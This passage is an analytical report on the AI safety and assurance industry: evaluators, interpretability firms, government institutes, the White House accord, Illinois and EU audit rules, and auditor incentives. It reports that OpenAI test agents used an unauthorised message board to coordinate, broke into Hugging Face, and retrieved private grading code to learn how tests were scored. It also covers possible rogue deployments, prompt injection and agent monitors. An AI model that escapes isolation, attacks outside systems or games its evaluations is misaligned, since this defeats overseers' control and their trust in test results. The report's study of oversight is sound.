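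### Non-profit evaluators and government institutes

METR, a non-profit organisation in California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It started as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano had founded, and became independent in December 2023. Its product is a public assessment. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

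Donations pay for nearly all of this work. METR's first institutional-scale grant came through the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative housed at the conference organiser TED. The project also supported the research institute RAND, whose parallel work focused on people misusing AI, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR also earns a little from advising the European Union's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it makes significant use of free access to the companies' models.

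Apollo Research, the evaluator that focuses on deception, started in London in 2023, also with money from donors. Unlike METR, it has since become a company.

Governments began setting up their own evaluators in 2023, because ministers wanted advice from people who did not work for an AI company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and researches how to make them safer. With £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, it is far larger than any of the non-profit evaluators. It recruited heavily from the companies it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, and he now leads Resolution. The institute also helps fund METR, one of the non-profit evaluators.

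The American counterpart has had a harder time. It was also founded in 2023, is part of the standards agency NIST and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had about ten people working on AI safety in the 2025 staff count. Congress had still not given it a basis in law in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to do so and to authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). An institute that depends on the support of whoever holds office may struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want.

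### Security and interpretability companies

AI security start-ups sell protection to ordinary businesses that use AI. One common danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email and the model follows it. A customer-service chatbot might read a message with such an instruction and send the attacker a customer's order history. The start-ups sell filters that look for these instructions, and tests that show a business where it is vulnerable. Lakera, a Swiss firm founded in 2021, gathered examples of attacks by publishing a game in which players tried to trick a chatbot into revealing a password.

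Venture investors financed these firms, and larger security companies bought many of them. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million. The buyers already sold firewalls and similar products to thousands of businesses, so they could add an AI filter to existing contracts. A small firm with a good filter but few customers had reason to sell. These purchases show that businesses will pay for protection against attacks on themselves, but they are poor evidence of demand for protecting anyone else.

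Interpretability companies sell a way to look inside a model. Developers usually can't tell from a model's weights why it gave a particular answer. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts or behaviours, then change those patterns to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Goodfire, founded in San Francisco in 2024, is the best-financed company specialising in AI interpretability. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among its investors. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That brought its total funding to $209 million, according to Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*.

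Goodfire's main product is a software platform that customers use alongside its researchers to examine, correct and monitor their models. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners, and describes two uses: controlling what a model learns and making scientific discoveries. In one project, Goodfire identified internal signs that a language model was making things up and used them in training, which cut the model's false statements by half. In another, Goodfire examined a biological model made by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

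Only part of this is safety work. A model that invents fewer facts is safer, but it is also a better product, and customers may pay for that reason alone. This gives Goodfire a commercial market that METR lacks. It also makes investors' enthusiasm for Goodfire weak evidence of how much anyone would pay for safety by itself.

### How the groups converged

In 2025 and 2026 these suppliers began to take on each other's work. Apollo Research changed the most. In January 2026 it left its sponsoring charity and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Apollo Research (2026) says it did this because demand for its work was growing too fast for a non-profit to meet. It raised money from venture investors, kept some philanthropic support and set up a separate product team. It also reserved two existing or future board seats for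 directors who are independent of the company and its funders. These directors may put the company's mission ahead of other considerations.

In February 2026, the product team introduced Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write and run software. It can block an agent's action before it deletes a company's code or leaks its data. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher detects 93 per cent of severe failures and raises false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of harmless actions. When agents act constantly, even a low false-alarm rate can block many harmless actions. If 10 of every 100,000 actions were dangerous, a monitor with a 93 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would catch about nine of them and also stop nearly 1,000 harmless ones.

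Apollo now both looks for AI misbehaviour and sells a defence against it. Underwriters Laboratories avoided a similar conflict of interest by refusing to consult for manufacturers whose products had failed. Apollo's product, Watcher, works with the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) promotes it by describing agents that lie to their users and delete data. Apollo relies on separate teams and the special board seats to keep its evaluations and sales apart. No evidence has emerged that sales have affected the evaluations, but the product is less than a year old.

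Consultancies may also start testing the most capable models. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, and businesses that already test AI for corporate clients are one alternative. The UK government is encouraging new suppliers with an £11 million fund for ways of checking highly capable AI, which was due to take its first applications in spring 2026. Research groups have also begun to investigate incidents. For example, Redwood's chief scientist helped examine how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

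On 16 November 2026, after that summer's accidents and the pledges that followed, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four suppliers would work inside the company: METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the assignments. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest recent training run of one type. Goodfire will help monitor and correct models during training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

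OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for $5 billion or more, at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The article says OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* says the talks were about either a purchase or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at Goodfire.

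Goodfire reportedly declined to sell itself to OpenAI because it thought it could be more useful as a separate company, though it isn't clear whether OpenAI ever made a formal offer. If the sale had gone through, OpenAI would have owned one of the few firms that can examine the inside of a frontier model, and its competitors might have stopped sharing their models with Goodfire. A security company that buys Lakera doesn't create this problem, because it doesn't build the models that Lakera protects.

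### How big is it?

A 2025 staff count found about 1,100 people worldwide working full-time to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and similar work. The same author estimated 400 in 2022. Some of the increase arose because the newer list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. The 2025 count also includes in-house teams and campaign groups, which a strict count of the safety industry would leave out.

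The UK government counts far more people in Britain alone. It estimates that 524 companies with about 12,500 staff worked in the country's AI assurance market in 2024 and added £1.01 billion to the economy, an average of about 24 people and £1.9 million per company. The first estimate covers work on the gravest dangers, while the British one includes many people who help ordinary businesses check or document their use of AI. Third parties make up a relatively small part of the British total.

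Figures for single organisations are easier to interpret:

| Organisation | Staff in the 2025 count | Money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 31 | Budget of about $8.2 million in 2025 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | Donations, fees and venture capital; total not public |
| Goodfire | 29 | $209 million raised by February 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | £66 million a year |
| CAISI (United States) | 10 | No funding authorised in law by June 2026 |

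The new grant to Redwood alone, at about $35 million a year, is more than four times METR's budget as listed in a charity profile, Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. METR has hired more people since, so its budget may have grown.

Funding has been growing faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026, while the number of technical safety researchers grew by about 21 per cent a year over a longer period. Coefficient Giving finds more promising projects than people to work on them, so some of the new money will go on higher salaries and on computing power for grantees' experiments. The amount of checking will therefore grow more slowly than the grants.

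All of this is small compared with spending on AI itself. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $350 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. Coefficient Giving's grants that year were about a thousandth of that. The comparison is rough, because those data centres also run products that people already use, and because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. There is a similar gap in what investors provide, with $150 million going to Goodfire and $30 billion to Anthropic in the same month.

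Public spending in Britain is less lopsided. The country's main research funder will spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That averages £400 million a year, about six times the AI Security Institute's £66 million.

Forecasts of the industry's size deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. The British government expects the country's AI assurance market to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. A market worth $1 billion in 2024 would reach about $12 billion by 2035 if it grew by 25 per cent a year, and about $40 billion if it grew by 40 per cent.

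Forecasters also start from different totals. One may count only compliance software, another may add consultants' fees, and a third may include security products that protect AI as well as other things. British government publications give figures of 524 companies and 161 "UK-based assurance firms", so even one department's totals can differ by a factor of three. Commercial research firms sell their forecasts largely to suppliers and investors who hope for growth, and they seldom publish enough of their method for an outsider to check it.

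### An industry that came before its accidents

By one account, AI's safety industry is unusual because much of it formed before any large accident and many of the people who built it came from AI companies. The dates support the claim about timing for groups that work on catastrophic risk. Donors were paying for research by 2015, and METR, Apollo and the British institute were all at work in 2023, three years before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. The bias auditors and security start-ups fit the older pattern better, since they responded to discrimination and attacks that had already occurred. OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire also followed its own security breaches.

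The AI safety industry's closeness to AI companies has precedents. Manufacturers who owned boilers founded the Manchester inspection association, and INPO borrows its inspectors from the companies that run reactors. But boiler owners and nuclear companies paid for those bodies because they stood to lose from an accident. In AI, experts organised first, and donors funded them before the companies had much reason to pay.

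Because the industry started early, METR already had people who could investigate when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But starting early also meant that AI evaluators had no record of past accidents to work from, whereas Hartford's inspectors could compare a cracked plate with hundreds of earlier explosions. The evaluators' tests for loss of control therefore rest more on theory and small experiments.

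The experts' shared background is harder to judge. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to test them. Both points can be true, and the field's growth alone won't remove the difficulty. METR's founder, Barnes, says METR needs staff who might otherwise work at a frontier developer, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models.

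## What makes AI companies pay for outside checks?

Donors paid for most early checks of advanced AI because the companies that built it had little reason to. Accidents, laws, customers' contracts, reputation and the threat of regulation can each give companies a reason to pay. So far, these pressures have led to less checking than its value would justify, according to *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in March 2026.

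In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt gives the group's four reasons why AI companies may not pay for outside checks. Regulators have not made clear what they expect. Many companies don't know what an independent assessor could do for them, and many know little about the risks of the newest systems. Companies also worry about exposing their proprietary systems to an outsider.

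These reasons fit some buyers better than others. A hospital that uses a chatbot may not know that an outsider could test it. Frontier developers know the risks of their models better than almost anyone, so ignorance can't be holding them back. The fear of exposing secrets and the lack of a rule requiring outside checks explain their behaviour better. Doubts about the quality of the checks probably matter too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure, and a company gains little from a result that nobody trusts.

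At a workshop that Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow, 46 per cent of 76 respondents picked legislation as a promising way to raise demand for outside checks, and 41 per cent picked more openness through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. British assurance firms also told the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that regulation could bring them customers. People who sell or study assurance would gain from such laws, so their answers are not neutral. But the history of factory safety supports their answers, since most employers did little about dangerous machines until compensation laws made injuries expensive.

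### Accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was probably to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers.

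The incident weakened confidence in OpenAI's own testing as well as its security. On 19 July, by OpenAI's account, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. An agent that knows how a test is scored can pass it without having the qualities the test is meant to measure. This gave customers and officials more reason to want outside test results, though an outsider's test can have the same flaw.

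Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also reached outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects these disclosures with a promise about hacking that six companies made at the White House in September. In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organisations work inside the company. The order of events suggests that the accidents increased demand for outside checks, but OpenAI has not published what it would have done without them.

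Lawsuits may add to the pressure. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company announced its embedded evaluators, and alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A company being sued would like to show the court that independent experts had examined its precautions, but a written warning from an outsider would help the other side if the company had ignored it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. Some workshop participants in Glasgow favoured a legal safe harbour, which would protect companies from some claims if an assessor had checked their systems. That would reduce the legal risk of hiring an assessor.

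The new demand brought the investigators little extra income. METR takes no money from AI companies, so OpenAI provided staff time and access to its records for the investigation but paid no fee. Some of the new demand also had causes other than accidents. In May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, Illinois legislators passed a law requiring audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes related measures in California and Virginia, including plans to register or license auditors.

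### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which has four commitments. Each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and must make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team must confirm that this monitoring works and that any problems get fixed. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments". An independent committee of its board must oversee the work and receive reports from the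 internal teams and the external auditor or evaluator.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designed a filter to block 90 per cent of requests for help with a chemical weapon, an auditor could confirm that it does and give it a clean report, although one request in ten would get through. The auditor might object to the 90 per cent target, but the commitment does not require the auditor to do so.

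The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
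| Say when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors would check them against are due. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be partly judging its own advice. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies had four weeks to find auditors in a field with few qualified firms, so some may name an evaluator they already work with. OpenAI's embedded evaluators could arguably meet the September wording, which accepts an "auditor or evaluator", but the December commitment mentions only an auditor.

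*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory duties, though a company that falsely told customers it had hired an auditor might still break ordinary laws against deception. The main sanction is embarrassment, which works only if the public learns who missed a deadline or ignored a bad report. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

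The companies may have signed the accord partly to avoid stricter rules. British boiler owners founded the Manchester inspection association in 1854 for the same reason, and the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law. But the White House has done little to make the threat of regulation credible. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

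Congress and the states were a more plausible threat. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House were circulating a draft AI bill, and OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders that same week, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. One federal rule would spare developers from following several state rules. Some signatories may also want stricter rules for their own sake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of the most capable models and described the accord as only "a start".

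### Illinois

Illinois has gone further than any other state by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Like California and New York, it also requires them to disclose how they manage severe risks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 and the house passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

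The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The revenue threshold exempts a small company that trains a very large model, even if the model is as dangerous as a big company's. The rule applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

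From the same date, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

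The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these and related duties. The report must describe any important departures, assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company follows a plan it wrote itself. The plan must explain how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act does not say how many tests they must run. A company that expects a strict audit may therefore have a reason to promise less in its plan.

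The auditor gets much better access than most outside evaluators have had. The developer must provide all materials that the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may limit note-taking and copying. These limits make sense when a document describes how to steal a model's weights, but they could make it harder for the auditor to support a criticism later.

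The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could in principle have collected the auditors' fees too and hired the auditors itself.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and why. Readers will learn the auditor's overall judgement, but they will see less of the evidence if companies interpret "trade secrets" broadly.

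A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. These sums are small for these companies. One with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than an hour. If an audit cost $2 million, a company that cared only about the first penalty would save money by skipping the audit. Most will probably comply anyway, because a public lawsuit by a state would worry customers and investors more than the fine.

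Illinois would let a future federal rule replace its requirements only if that rule called for independent audits roughly as strict or stricter. Developers therefore can't avoid the audits merely by following a weaker federal reporting rule, though Congress could still override the state law.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers more companies than the Illinois law but requires less outside checking than many people assume. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run medical devices.

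The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave and reduce serious risks, but they may do the testing themselves. The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help.

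The demand for outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. Under the second exemption, the shortage of evaluators could become a lawful reason not to hire one.

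Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

A breach of the Act's rules for general-purpose models can cost a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million, or 300 times the highest Illinois penalty for one violation. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines in August 2026. A company that skipped an external test would not automatically be fined if it had met its legal duties by other means.

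EU lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives companies less reason to pay for checks now, but even once the rules apply, many companies, such as makers of hiring or credit-scoring software, can certify their own systems. The rules require a check by an approved private body mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for products like medical devices that already needed an outside check under older laws.

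The wait matters to assurance providers because regulation had been one of their main sources of work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) named the EU's AI Act and New York City's bias-audit law as incentives for assurance, and noted that the US government was reviewing rules that might hold back American companies.

### Customers and investors

Corporate buyers can demand checks without waiting for a law. Before a bank buys an AI system, its security staff usually send the supplier a questionnaire, often with hundreds of questions, such as where the supplier stores customers' data, whether it trains models on that data and who has tested how well the system resists attacks. Banks do this partly because their regulators hold them responsible for risks that suppliers bring in. The contract may then require the supplier to keep a certificate or let the bank inspect its records.

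A certificate saves a supplier from proving the same things to every customer. Suppose a supplier spends $300,000 a year answering 200 questionnaires, each taking 15 hours at $100 an hour. If customers accept a certificate in place of half the answers, the supplier saves $150,000 a year and may also close sales sooner. It would pay for a certificate that costs less than $150,000 a year even if it expected to learn nothing from the audit.

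ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, serves this purpose for AI. A certified company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects on people, record how it handles them and correct its failures. The company hires a certification body, which examines it, returns at least once a year and repeats the full assessment every three years. Customers can see the certificate but usually not the auditor's report. Amazon's cloud business was certified in 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, well before any American law required an audit of frontier models.

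Customers ask mostly about dangers to themselves, not to bystanders. Buyers with more at stake can be more demanding. Imperial College London found that demand for assurance in British defence and security comes partly from wanting the operational advantage of AI that works, and partly from how serious a failure would be. But assurers told the Glasgow workshop that customers rarely ask for monitoring once a system is in use, although an AI agent can start to fail long after it passed its tests. Insurers may one day require such checks, but Partnership on AI thinks they first need a more developed assurance industry to rely on.

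Frontier developers also need the confidence of people who have no contract with them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White House that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Investors' confidence may matter more. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". An independent assessment could make such a decision easier to defend. But investors and the public hear that a company has hired an auditor long before they can judge the audit, so a company that cares only about its reputation has little reason to choose a demanding auditor.

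The table compares what these sources of demand produce. In every row, the company being checked either chooses the checker or controls the checker's access.

| Source of demand | Who hires the checker | How often | What is published | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: METR's investigation of OpenAI | Nobody; donors fund METR and OpenAI gives access | Once | METR's findings | No fixed sum; California is suing over the attack |
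| Threat of regulation: White House accord | The company | No interval set; auditor due by 31 December 2026 | No audit report required | No penalty |
| Law: Illinois SB 315 | The company | Yearly from 2028 | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| Law: EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The company | For each new model, with exceptions | Summary, where it helps to manage the risk | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million, if the company breaches the Act itself |
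| Law: EU rules for high-risk uses | The company, where the Act requires an outsider | Before sale, then periodically, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Certificate details for some systems | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| Customers' contracts: ISO/IEC 42001 | The supplier | Yearly, with a full assessment every three years | The certificate, usually not the report | Lost certificate and sales |
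| Reputation: OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | By agreement; four months for Apollo's team | Depends on the agreement | Bad publicity |

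## What happens when the audited company pays its auditor?

An auditor that reports bad news about a paying client may lose the client. Most of the outside checks now planned for AI carry this risk, because the developer both chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers have measured how such arrangements affect audits in other fields. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they also changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of a group of factories to see whether the audits became more truthful.

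### The auditor's calculation

Suppose an auditor finds that a client falls short of the standard. It can say so and risk losing the client, or pass the client and risk getting caught. On money alone, a false pass pays when

*F* > *p* × *L*

Here *F* is the future profit that the false pass protects, *p* is the chance that somebody detects it, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose.

In an invented example, an auditor has five clients, each worth $1 million in future profit. A client that fails its audit will leave. An auditor caught giving a false pass loses its licence and all five clients, worth $5 million. A false pass protects $1 million, so it is profitable only if the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average, and at 30 per cent it costs $1.5 million.

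A fine of $5 million on top of the lost licence would lower the break-even rate to 10 per cent. But a fine of any size has no effect if nobody checks the auditor's work. A ban like the one in Illinois on fees that depend on the result leaves the calculation mostly unchanged, because the auditor is tempted by next year's fee.

The number of rival auditors matters because a client that fails its audit will leave only if another auditor might pass it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that each rival would be willing to pass the client.

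| Rival auditors | Chance that at least one would pass the client | Profit a false pass protects, on average | Detection rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0 | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | $300,000 | 6% |
| 2 | 51% | $510,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 76% | $760,000 | 15% |
| 10 | 97% | $970,000 | 19% |

The first rival makes the most difference, and each later one adds less. Rivals can also win some of the auditor's other clients, which leaves it with less to lose if it is caught giving a false pass. If it had only two clients left and a client that failed its audit was sure to leave, the auditor would earn more by being honest only if more than 50 per cent of false passes were detected.

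The calculation leaves out conscience, and many auditors would refuse to sign a false report at any price. It still predicts which arrangements put honest auditors under pressure and help lenient ones win business.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute since 1996. Each plant of the type studied in the experiment hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

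Audit prices suggested that these safeguards weren't working. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator. The sample included all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, and most were textile factories.

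| | Old arrangement (240 plants) | New arrangement (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks of the auditor's readings | None until a survey near the end | 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
| Readings that were false passes | 29% | About 5% |

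Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. An auditor could not expect to falsify many readings without being caught. If the checkers picked readings independently, there was an 89 per cent chance that they would recheck at least one of ten false readings.

In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor by how far its readings differed from the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

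The readings for particles in chimney gases show how auditors misreported under the old arrangement. They reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, and put 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. Rechecks found 59 per cent of these plants over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just below the limit, where it passes without looking suspiciously low.

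Across all pollutants, the new arrangement cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Firms that audited plants under both arrangements at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the result can't be explained by the new arrangement attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new arrangement polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. This estimate is less certain than the result for false passes, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that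 the extreme readings were genuine.

The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator was more likely to respond severely. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's power. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, the figure was below 10 per cent.

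The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new group got all of them. With only 473 plants, separate groups for each change would have been too small to give clear answers. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient one. If auditors get a higher fee but no rechecks, they can keep the extra money without doing a better audit. If rechecks are the only change, an auditor who hopes to be hired again still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

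The effect of the accuracy bonus can be partly separated from the effects of the other changes because the bonus began a year later. The pollution that auditors reported under the new arrangement fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but everyone in the new group received it at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package works, but weaker evidence that having someone other than the client pay the auditor would be enough.

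The researchers tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. Two years may have been too short for plants and auditors to find ways around the package, for instance by bribing the people who did the rechecks.

### Car inspectors, credit raters and factory auditors

Drivers getting an emissions test are like companies hiring an auditor, because they choose and pay the tester and want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State. Where the state fixes the price of a test, stations can't compete on price, but passing a driver may bring them years of repair and servicing work.

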